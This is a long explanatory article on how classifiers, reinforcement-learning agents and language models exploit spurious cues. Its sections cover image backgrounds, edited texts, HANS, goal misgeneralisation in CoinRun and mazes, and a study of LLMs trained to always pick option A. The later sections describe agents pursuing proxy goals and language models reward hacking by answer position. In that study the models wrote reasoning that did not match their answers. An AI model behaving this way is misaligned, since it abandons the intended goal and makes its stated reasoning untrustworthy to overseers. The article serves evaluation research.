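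Every picture in this comparison was a composite, so pasting alone can't explain the trend. The trend also persisted after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, for visible edges. They couldn't completely separate an unrelated background from one in which the object looks out of place. The curve also had a different shape when they measured relatedness with a dictionary-like hierarchy of categories instead. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the background became less related to the object.

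Bersch and colleagues also looked inside a network that divides each picture into patches. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. The correct category was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the top answer with the runner-up corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, although the researchers had tuned the rule on the same pictures. A network can therefore detect the intended evidence and still answer wrongly when the background conflicts with it.

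### Edited texts

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, without making unnecessary changes. This is an evidence swap, because the opinion changes while the genre, the plot and most of the wording stay the same. A Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network, classified 79.3% of the original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. The accuracy of BERT, an early language model from Google, fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%.

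These accuracies don't determine the flip rate. The Bi-LSTM could have changed its answer on anywhere from 35% to 76% of the pairs, depending on how often it got both examples in a pair wrong. A tester needs to score each pair as a unit. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) scored related examples this way in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked experts, usually the dataset's creators, to make small edits to test examples that typically changed the correct answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every example right.

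BERT correctly classified 93.8% of the original film reviews, 84.2% of the edited versions, and both versions in 77.8% of pairs. These figures imply that it almost never got both versions wrong. It must therefore have given the same answer to both versions in roughly 22% of pairs, even though the edit had reversed the opinion.

Other models did much worse. One task was to decide which word a phrase describes. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A grammar parser that scored 95.7% on a standard test had a consistency of 17.3%. It seems to have relied on the words just before the phrase and mostly ignored the phrase itself.

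The edited examples could have been harder, so the researchers took four of the ten tests themselves, using examples they hadn't written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. Their largest drop was on a reading test where the model lost 15.1 points, so extra difficulty may explain a good part of that result but little of the model's drop on film reviews. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a contrast set can reveal a model's failures but can't confirm that it has learned the task. They don't expect more data of the usual kind to help, because it would contain similar biases.

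### Sentence pairs that defeat word overlap

Some testers build new examples that keep the cue and change the correct answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected such models answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In MNLI, a large training set written by crowd workers, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

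The HANS test contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. Four models that had done well on MNLI's own test were nearly perfect on pairs where the shortcut worked, but mostly scored below 10% where it failed. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

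McCoy and colleagues suspect that any set of sentence pairs written by crowd workers would encourage the same shortcut. If so, a second such set would be a poor test of whether a model uses it.

These scores are now out of date. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) lists an overall HANS score of 77.1% for RoBERTa-large, a larger successor to BERT, compared with 62.5% for BERT. Testing current language models requires different edits, such as rewording mathematics problems.

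### Counterfactual invariance

Testers can't always produce the edited input they need. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what ordinary data can reveal instead. Let *Z* be the cue, and let *X*(*z*) be the input that would have existed if the cue had taken the value *z* and everything else had been the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, except in cases with zero probability,

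*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′

An invariant model has a flip rate of 0% for every cue swap. Nobody can check this directly in ordinary data, because they contain only one version of each input. But an invariant model must produce a certain statistical pattern, which depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

With cows and camels, the label causes the input, because the species determines what the camera records. An invariant classifier uses only the parts of the picture that the ground doesn't affect. Among cows, these parts are unrelated to the ground, so the classifier must answer "cow" equally often for cows on grass and cows on sand. The same holds among camels. In symbols, *f*(*X*) ⟂ *Z* | *Y*, which means the answer is independent of the cue *Z* once we know the label *Y*. Tests scored by group check for this pattern.

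A classifier that ignores the ground can still answer "cow" more often on grass than on sand. In the original training country, the shape classifier answers "cow" for 74% of the photographs with grass and 26% of those with sand, because most of the animals on grass are cows. A tester who required equal overall rates would wrongly reject it.

Now suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, based on its text. The input causes the label, because people vote after reading the review. The designers don't want the prediction to depend on whether the review is positive. But people who buy books may write more positive reviews and also vote more generously, which links positive reviews to helpful votes. In this case, an invariant model's predictions must be statistically independent of the review's sentiment overall, written *f*(*X*) ⟂ *Z*.

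Among reviews with the same label, the predictions of a model that is invariant to sentiment may still be related to sentiment. Readers may have voted a positive review helpful because it was about a book, but are more likely to have voted a negative one helpful because it was well written. A tester who looked for equal predictions within each label could therefore reject an invariant model. If sentiment and helpfulness are linked only through how someone selected reviews for the dataset, and sentiment carries no useful information of its own, the tester should compare predictions within each label.

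Veitch and colleagues tested this on clothing reviews, where the label causes the text because reviewers write to explain their score. They changed the spelling of "the" and "a" so that it carried a clue to the score. They then compared two penalties for training BERT, one for departing from the pattern within each label and one for departing from the overall pattern. The within-label penalty reduced the flip rate to 1.4%. The overall penalty got it no lower than 2.8% and also hurt accuracy.

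A model can be equally accurate on different backgrounds without being invariant to them. If half the cows on grass and half the cows on sand were brown and the rest white, a classifier that recognised only white cows on grass and only brown cows on sand would be right about half the cows in each place. Yet editing the images to change only the ground would flip its answer for every cow, revealing a dependence that comparing the two accuracies would miss.

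Invariance can also make a model less accurate. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant model with the lowest training error is also the best invariant model in any domain where only the non-causal link between cue and label has changed. But a model that isn't invariant may do even better, because invariance can mean discarding information that is useful in every domain.

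### How edits mislead

Edits leave traces that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell original film reviews from rewritten ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects alone and tested it on pictures with the object removed. It classified about 23% of them correctly, roughly twice the rate of guessing, probably because the size of the hole gave a clue to the missing object. A model may therefore change its answer because of the edit's side effects. Testers can check for this with a sham edit, which alters the input in the same way but leaves the cue intact. The same-class backgrounds served this purpose, and so did swapping random patches of the COVID-19 X-rays for comparison with swapping the side markers.

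Some features are impossible to change alone. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't identify the features involved, as Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. A tester therefore wouldn't know which parts of the scan to edit. Even when a feature is visible, an edit may change only some of it. Veitch and colleagues reversed the sentiment of some reviews by swapping positive and negative adjectives from a list, which doesn't change opinions expressed in other ways.

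Editors also change only what occurs to them. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each film review, and on average the places that both changed made up only about a quarter of the places that either changed. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a sentence about two children eating pizza. An editor could contradict it by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three", and a model that learns from the first edit may learn to rely only on verbs.

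Joshi and He trained models on examples with one type of edit and tested them on examples with other types. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that type but only 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on a similar number of unedited examples scored 69.3% on the negation edits. A developer who trained and tested only on inserted words would have missed the low score on negation edits.

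Joshi and He use a simple linear model to show why this happens. If editors change only some of the intended features, the unedited ones look as irrelevant as the spurious cues. Under their assumptions, training on the edited data gives a worse model than training on the original data unless the edited features carry at least about 77% of the intended signal.

Edits can even strengthen a cue. According to He's slides, 52% of the original sentence pairs with a negation word were contradictions, compared with 66% in the edited data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples were no better for training than a similar number of ordinary ones, but still describes them as valuable for testing.

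The hardest cues to test are those that a model needs but shouldn't use alone. For example, "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", and removing "don't" should change the answer, so a high flip rate is correct here. But the model is wrong if it answers "contradiction" whenever "don't" appears, even when "I love dogs" is paired with "I don't love cats". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* separates these cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Negation words often have high necessity and low sufficiency, while a director's name in a film review has little of either.

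A tester can swap the director's name and expect the same answer. To test for over-reliance on "don't", the tester has to keep the word and change the rest of the sentence, which adds new features that the model may not understand. The same paper shows how much this matters when testing for reliance on word overlap. RoBERTa-large got only 56.2% right on the HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut fails, but 93.6% right on high-overlap MNLI pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first.

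HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so unfamiliar grammar may explain some of the low scores on it. The MNLI pairs, on the other hand, may be too easy. Of the 261 training examples that McCoy and colleagues counted as contradicting the shortcut, 133 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could answer them correctly by using another shortcut.

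### Heat maps as a guide to what to edit

A tester has to suspect a cue before making an edit. Many start with a heat map, like the saliency maps of the COVID-19 X-rays. This can work well when the cue is visible and occupies its own part of the picture, like a watermark. But *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) points out that some methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random weights. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based maps, which estimate the effect of tiny changes to the input, as only weakly faithful to the model. It adds that a swan's head, neck or wings can each be enough to recognise it, so a map that highlights only the head doesn't prove that the model uses the wrong evidence.

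Kang and colleagues use a method closer to editing the picture. Their networks divide a picture into 196 patches and can process it with a patch missing, so the gap doesn't need to be filled. The researchers remove one patch at a time and record how much the network's confidence in the correct answer falls. They then divide the average effect of removing a patch outside a box drawn around the object by the average effect of removing one inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

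The method would miss a cue inside the box, such as a tag on a cow's ear. It could also miss redundant cues. If the ground and a fence both suggest "cow", removing a patch of either may change little, and both will look unimportant.

For cues that people can't see, Achara and colleagues compare maps over a whole dataset. They rank the regions that matter to a diagnostic model, then compare this ranking with that of a model trained to recognise the patient's sex. If the rankings match more closely than they would for a diagnostic model trained on balanced data, this suggests that the diagnostic model uses features related to sex. The match is only a correlation, since two models can use the same region for different reasons. Even a faithful map of the cow photographs would have this limit. If it highlights the strip beneath the cow, the classifier may be responding to the colour of the grass,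 its texture or the cow's shadow, and a tester would have to change each one separately to find out.

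## Agents that pursue the wrong goal and still pass

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per input, an agent takes a series of actions, such as moves in a video game, and each action affects what it meets next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a numerical reward for what it achieves and makes the actions that led to reward more likely. An agent can learn a proxy goal, which calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but different behaviour in some others. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the proxy goal. This can happen in language models too, but the clearest experiments use simple games.

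### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't played. A program can generate as many levels as a tester wants, each with different obstacles, but the coin is always at the far right.

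In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward was specified correctly, since agents earned it only by collecting the coin, but going right had always led them to the coin in training and so earned just as much.

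*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment, in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. A character that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead plausibly came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, with the coin visible behind it, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin less often than they would expect of an agent that couldn't see it, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

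One of these agents would also have passed a test on another 50,000 new levels if the coin had been at the end of each one. An agent that sought the coin and an agent that went right would both have reached the end and earned the reward, so the extra levels would only have made the score more precise, without showing which goal the agent was pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents learned to find the coin anywhere in the test levels, even though its position in training varied only within the last fifth of each level.

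### A partner that goes the wrong way

Langosco and colleagues changed CoinRun to expose a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues describe another case, in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it.

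Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it despite the penalties and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information to recognise the mistake. Testing the agent in new worlds with new obstacles would not have revealed the problem as long as the partner went to the right spheres.

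### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally describes when this can happen. Its main example is a mouse in a maze. The intended goal, *R*, is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal, *R*′, is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is.

A level *θ* is one layout of the maze, and a policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions. The return *V*<sub>R</sub>(*π*; *θ*) is the total reward that the policy earns on average in that level under goal *R*, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal:

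argmax<sub>*π*</sub> *V*<sub>R′</sub>(*π*; *θ*) ⊆ argmax<sub>*π*</sub> *V*<sub>R</sub>(*π*; *θ*)

A maze with the cheese in the corner meets this condition. For the other kind of level, we need the regret of a policy, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible:

*G*(*π*; *θ*) = max<sub>*π*\*</sub> *V*<sub>R</sub>(*π*\*; *θ*) − *V*<sub>R</sub>(*π*; *θ*)

A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal has regret greater than *C*. The definition requires only one such policy because several policies can be equally good for the proxy. A mouse that pursues the corner could go there and stay, or go there and then fetch the cheese, which would leave it with very little regret. A tester may therefore catch the proxy goal on a distinguishing level, but isn't guaranteed to.

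In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share *α* of training levels and a larger share *β* of deployment levels are *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when *α* is close to 0 and *β* is close to 1.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return. It assumes returns scaled from 0 to 1, and it allows for imperfect training by accepting any policy whose average return is within *ε* of the best. If *α* ≤ *ε*, then some policy *π* that training could accept pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. For this policy,

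*G*(*π*; training) ≤ *ε*, but *G*(*π*; deployment) > *βC*

where *G* is now the average regret over the levels in each setting. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and does so in a costly way on every distinguishing level. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. On the others it loses at most 1 per level, and they make up a share *α* of training, so its average loss is at most *α*.

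The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation but differ sharply elsewhere. Training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal.

The second theorem concerns training that aims to minimise regret on whatever mix of levels makes it largest:

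min<sub>*π*</sub> max<sub>*Λ*</sub> *G*(*π*; *Λ*)

Here *Λ* is any mix of the available levels. The policy is assumed to see the whole level, so an ideal policy could have zero regret everywhere. A policy within *ε* of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most *ε* on every mix, including the one in deployment (*G*(*π*; deployment) ≤ *ε*), however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training data. The guarantee can be weaker if the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

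### What an average return can hide

The calculation in the first proof also applies to tests. Suppose a share *t* of the test levels are distinguishing, and an agent makes mistakes only on those. If its average regret on them is *g*, its average return on the whole test falls by *t* × *g*. Since *g* can't exceed 1, the fall can't exceed *t*. If 2% of the levels are distinguishing, even an agent that fails all of them loses at most 0.02 in average return.

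The loss will often be smaller, because an agent can achieve the intended goal by accident. Suppose a reference agent gets 95% of coins wherever they are. A second agent, which goes to the right, also gets 95% of coins when they are at the end of the level, but only 59% when they are in random places. On a test of 1,000 levels, 20 of them with randomly placed coins, the expected scores are 95.0% and 94.3%. The standard error of each score is about 0.7 points, so the tester would probably dismiss the difference as luck.

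Scoring the 20 levels separately would make the problem obvious. The agent that goes right would get about 12 of those coins, and the chance of the reference agent getting 12 or fewer is about three in a million. As with worst-group accuracy, though, the tester has to know which levels to score separately.

The bound also shows how close an agent's average return must be to the best possible to rule out a serious problem. If it is within *δ* of the best, the agent's average regret on the distinguishing levels is at most *δ*/*t*. When 2% of levels are distinguishing, an agent whose average is only 0.01 below the best could still lose half the available return on those levels. To guarantee an average loss of no more than 0.1 on them, its overall average must be within 0.002 of the best. Testers seldom know the best possible average that precisely, partly because some randomly generated levels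 can't be completed at all.

### Training on levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the two approaches with a simulated mouse in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. Most training mazes had the cheese in the corner, and the rest had it in a random place. The researchers varied the share of random placements from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Every test maze had the cheese in a random place.

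One method trained the mouse on mazes drawn at random from this mixture. The others looked for mazes with high regret, which they estimated as the highest return ever achieved in a maze minus the current mouse's average return there. Some runs replaced the highest return so far with the exact best return, which a program can calculate for a small maze. These methods kept the mazes with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096 and trained the mouse on them repeatedly. If the mouse ignored cheese outside the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere would have high regret and tend to accumulate in the store. The most flexible method also made new mazes by changing the walls or the mouse's starting place in stored ones.

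| Training mazes with the cheese in a random place | Goal after training on random mazes | Goal after training on high-regret mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Corner | Corner, unless edits could move the cheese |
| More than 0% but under 1% | Corner | Depended on the method; cheese with the most advanced |
| 1% | Corner | Cheese with every method |
| About 10% | Cheese | Cheese |

The 10% that random training needed here is well above the 2% that worked in CoinRun. In another maze game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, 1% was enough. Even that figure depended on the input, which marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's once to make the dish easier to learn. When the input marked each position once, every method was fairly resistant to the proxy goal even at small shares. Developers therefore have no standard share to rely on.

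Longer training helped a little. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, the mouse trained on random mazes gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The regret-based methods also failed in several ways. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze by moving the cheese, and some mice reached it in most positions but failed in others. In a third game, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time on them. In this game, the most flexible method did worse than random training when it had to estimate regret. The mouse rarely got a high return on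 levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the best possible return there, and therefore the regret. The method worked much better when it was given the exact best return.

Regret is also different from difficulty. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected mazes for low return instead of high regret, around 80% of the stored mazes had no path to the cheese in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The mice did poorly even on ordinary mazes. A tester who looks for wrong goals in the lowest-scoring levels could likewise end up collecting levels that can't be solved.

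### Someone has to supply the levels and the reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that developers can train agents on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. Both assumptions are demanding. The second theorem covers every mix of the available levels but not situations outside that set. When no training maze had the cheese outside the corner, regret-based training succeeded only if the editing program could move the cheese. The researchers didn't need to tell the program which mazes would expose the proxy goal, but they had to let it create them.

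Testers can easily overlook situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Shah and colleagues trained agents for 25 steps at a time in a small world with apples to collect, monsters to avoid, and shields that protect against monsters. Monsters were almost always present during those steps, so it made sense to concentrate on shields. When the agents ran for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but still favored shields over apples afterward. Any number of new 25-step tests could have missed this. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time did almost as well as those trained for 200.

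The correct reward may also be unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects. The training reward is consistent with both goals, so neither a training program nor a tester can score the new maze until the designers decide which one they meant.

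Armstrong and colleagues tried to get around the lack of a reward in new situations. Their program used 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins and no reward to produce two candidate goals, both of which fitted the original training. A person then picked the right one. After further training, the agent got 71.70% of the coins. The method is proprietary to Aligned AI, where Armstrong works. It requires only one choice from a person, but it still needs levels in which the coin is in a different place than in the original training.

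### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent can also do badly on a distinguishing level because it can no longer play. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, so its low score doesn't show whether it would have followed a bad partner. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent still has the skills the intended goal needs and its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one.

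A test should therefore change what separates the two goals without changing what the agent's skills depend on. Moving the coin to another place that the character can reach does this. If the tester also added unfamiliar monsters, the agent might miss the coin either because it had the wrong goal or because it had lost a skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also confirmed that their agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and rescored the distinguishing levels as if the proxy goal were the real one. The agents that did badly by the intended goal did well by the proxy, which would be unlikely if they had lost their skills.

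Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal check, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. The estimated probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for paths to the place where the goal used to be and 0.07 for mostly random paths. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

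The distinction matters for safety as well as diagnosis, because an agent that has lost its skills may do nothing useful, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do a great deal of harm. For example, the agent with the bad partner would have scored better by moving at random.

### Behaviour and the goal inside the network

Even when an agent is clearly competent, several goals may fit its behavior. The CoinRun agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall, and it carried on through all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The agent's actions fitted the proxy goal of moving right, but its critic's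 estimates fitted that of reaching the wall, a mismatch the ordinary levels could not have revealed.

A goal can also be a good summary of behaviour without existing as a separate part of the network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then gave them pairs of objects to choose from. They assigned each object a score *s* for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

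P(chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

For 89.73% of the object pairs that Brown and Young hadn't used to fit the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore behaved much as if they had a stable ranking of objects, though this doesn't show that their networks store one. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' test with the yellow gem. Some agents were trained on one object and then another, and they kept a preference for features of the first even when the second didn't share them. A tester who considers only the latest training goal could miss these older preferences.

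Looking inside the policy can provide evidence that scores can't. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained a policy as a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that people can read. The rules showed that the agent had solved a fixed layout without learning the general goal. Most networks are too complicated to read this way, but researchers can still edit their internal signals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of a network tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the signals in those channels with signals from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's behaviour. This is good evidence that the network represents and uses the cheese's position. But the network pursued different goals in different contexts, so testers can't predict from this alone when the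 agent will go after the cheese.

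## Language models that answer correctly from the wrong evidence

Testers who move a camera trap know which photographs are new, because they know which cameras supplied the training data. A large language model learns from a great deal of the public web, so testers often can't tell whether a question, topic or style of writing is new to it. The model may even have seen the test questions with their answers. Testers also can't rely on the reasoning the model usually writes out to show how it reached an answer, because that reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

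Small experiments avoid some of this uncertainty because the researchers choose the final stage of training themselves. One from August 2026 resembles CoinRun, except that an answer position replaces the end of the level.

### A correct reward that always pointed to option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 1,266 multiple-choice questions. They adapted the questions, which had four options each, from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Some copies of each model trained on questions with the correct answer in a random position, and others trained on the same questions with the correct answer always at option A. The models earned reward only for choosing the correct answer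 and using the right format, so the reward for answers was always accurate.

The researchers then tested both kinds of copy on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 67% right after training on shuffled answers. After training on questions where the correct answer was always option A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the corresponding scores were 82% and 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, so models differed greatly in how readily they learned the shortcut, and size alone didn't explain the differences.

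If the correct answers in the test had also been at option A, the small Qwen model would have scored about 99%, far above the copy that had learned to solve the problems. This would have been true even if the questions had come from another country or another branch of mathematics. Checking the training data for wrong answers wouldn't have revealed the flaw either, because there were none.

Many of the models that chose A still worked out the right answer. In one example, the model correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but chose option A (3) instead of option D (2). Mishra and colleagues counted such mismatches in two ways. They compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and they separately asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. The table shows the share of test questions with a mismatch.

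| Model | Number check, trained on option A | AI judge, trained on option A | AI judge, trained on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.6% | 42.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 19.3% | 65.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 1.7% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.6% | 29.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 9.9% | 26.9% | 31.1% |

The two checks disagree widely about the 3-billion-parameter model, so the size of its gap is uncertain. The judge also found slightly more mismatches in the Gemma model after training on shuffled answers, which means the shortcut didn't cause all of them. But for the middle-sized models the increase is too large to dismiss. The order of training may have contributed to it. The models first practised giving a letter with no reasoning, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter.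 By the final stage, they had already learned to choose A before writing any reasoning.

The habit carried over to other questions. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smallest Qwen model in the table chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the copies trained on shuffled answers. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This was a single question, but swapping the options shows that the model was choosing by position and did not prefer the harmful text. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes similar experiments, in which models exploited hidden correlations even though the reward was correctly designed, and then applied the same tricks to new tasks.

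Mishra and colleagues tried to undo the habit with 200 more training steps on shuffled answers. Several models returned almost to normal on the mathematics questions. But two of the small Qwen model's three training runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and the model still chose killing in 70% of attempts when that option came first. A developer who checked only the mathematics score could have concluded too early that the repair had worked.

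### Written reasoning as evidence

The reasoning in this experiment revealed the shortcut because it contradicted the answer. If A had been correct, the same model would have written a sound calculation and chosen the matching option, and a reader would have assumed that the calculation led to the choice. Reading the reasoning therefore exposes the shortcut only on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the score would also expose it on those questions. The reasoning does help explain the wrong answers, because it shows that the model could still do the arithmetic.

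Checking only whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning can miss errors, because the reasoning sometimes supports a wrong answer. Mishra and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models a few worked examples in the prompt and arranged the options so that the answer was always A. On new questions, the models wrote reasoning that defended option A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%.

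Some models write "thinking" text before a shorter final answer, and the two can differ. In a 2026 study by Young, also described by Mishra and colleagues, open models received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, the thinking text mentioned it but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5% of cases, and in the remaining 44% either both texts mentioned the hint or neither did. Reading the thinking text will therefore reveal more of these cases than reading the answer alone, but a missing mention of the hint is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

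Testers can edit a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the original reasoning may have had little effect on it, but a model that corrects an inserted mistake will also keep its answer. In the study, larger models often depended less on their written reasoning.

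A model's confidence is no better as a guide. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, with details such as birth city and employer, and trained small models on most of the details for some of them. They varied how often a person's surname determined these details. When surnames carried no information, several methods could detect when a model was making up an answer about a person it had never read about. When surnames usually determined the answer, the same methods did much worse, because the models were as confident in their guesses as in facts they had learned. Training the models to answer "I don't know" also worked less well, and models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

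The researchers found a similar pattern in larger models, including GPT-5, on a set of factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the names in the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, although Wikipedia is only a rough substitute for the training data. When this overlap was higher, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more often across ten attempts, even when the answer was wrong. Asking a model the same question ten times has the same weakness as testing the cow classifier in ten grassy countries, because a misleading association can produce the same answer every time.

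### Detectors that recognise a publisher or a length

Smaller language models that sort texts into categories are easier to study, because researchers can inspect all the data from the final stage of training. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained one such model, XLM-RoBERTa, to detect fake news in Urdu. The fake articles in its training collection averaged 117 words, and the real ones averaged 35. The real articles were mostly brief news reports, while the fake ones included long opinion pieces. The model was 92.9% accurate on held-out articles from the same collection.

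In a second collection, real and fake articles were about the same length, 160 to 170 words. The model classified 99.7% of them as fake, for an accuracy of 50.1%. (Haroon also reports a "macro F1" of 0.005, but a detector that always gives the same answer on balanced data would score about 0.33.) A model trained on the second collection and tested on the first was 77.3% accurate.

A rule that long articles are fake would explain both the good score on the first collection and the failure on the second. If the second collection had also paired short news reports with long opinion pieces, the rule would have kept working, and the developer would have had an excellent score on data from new publishers.

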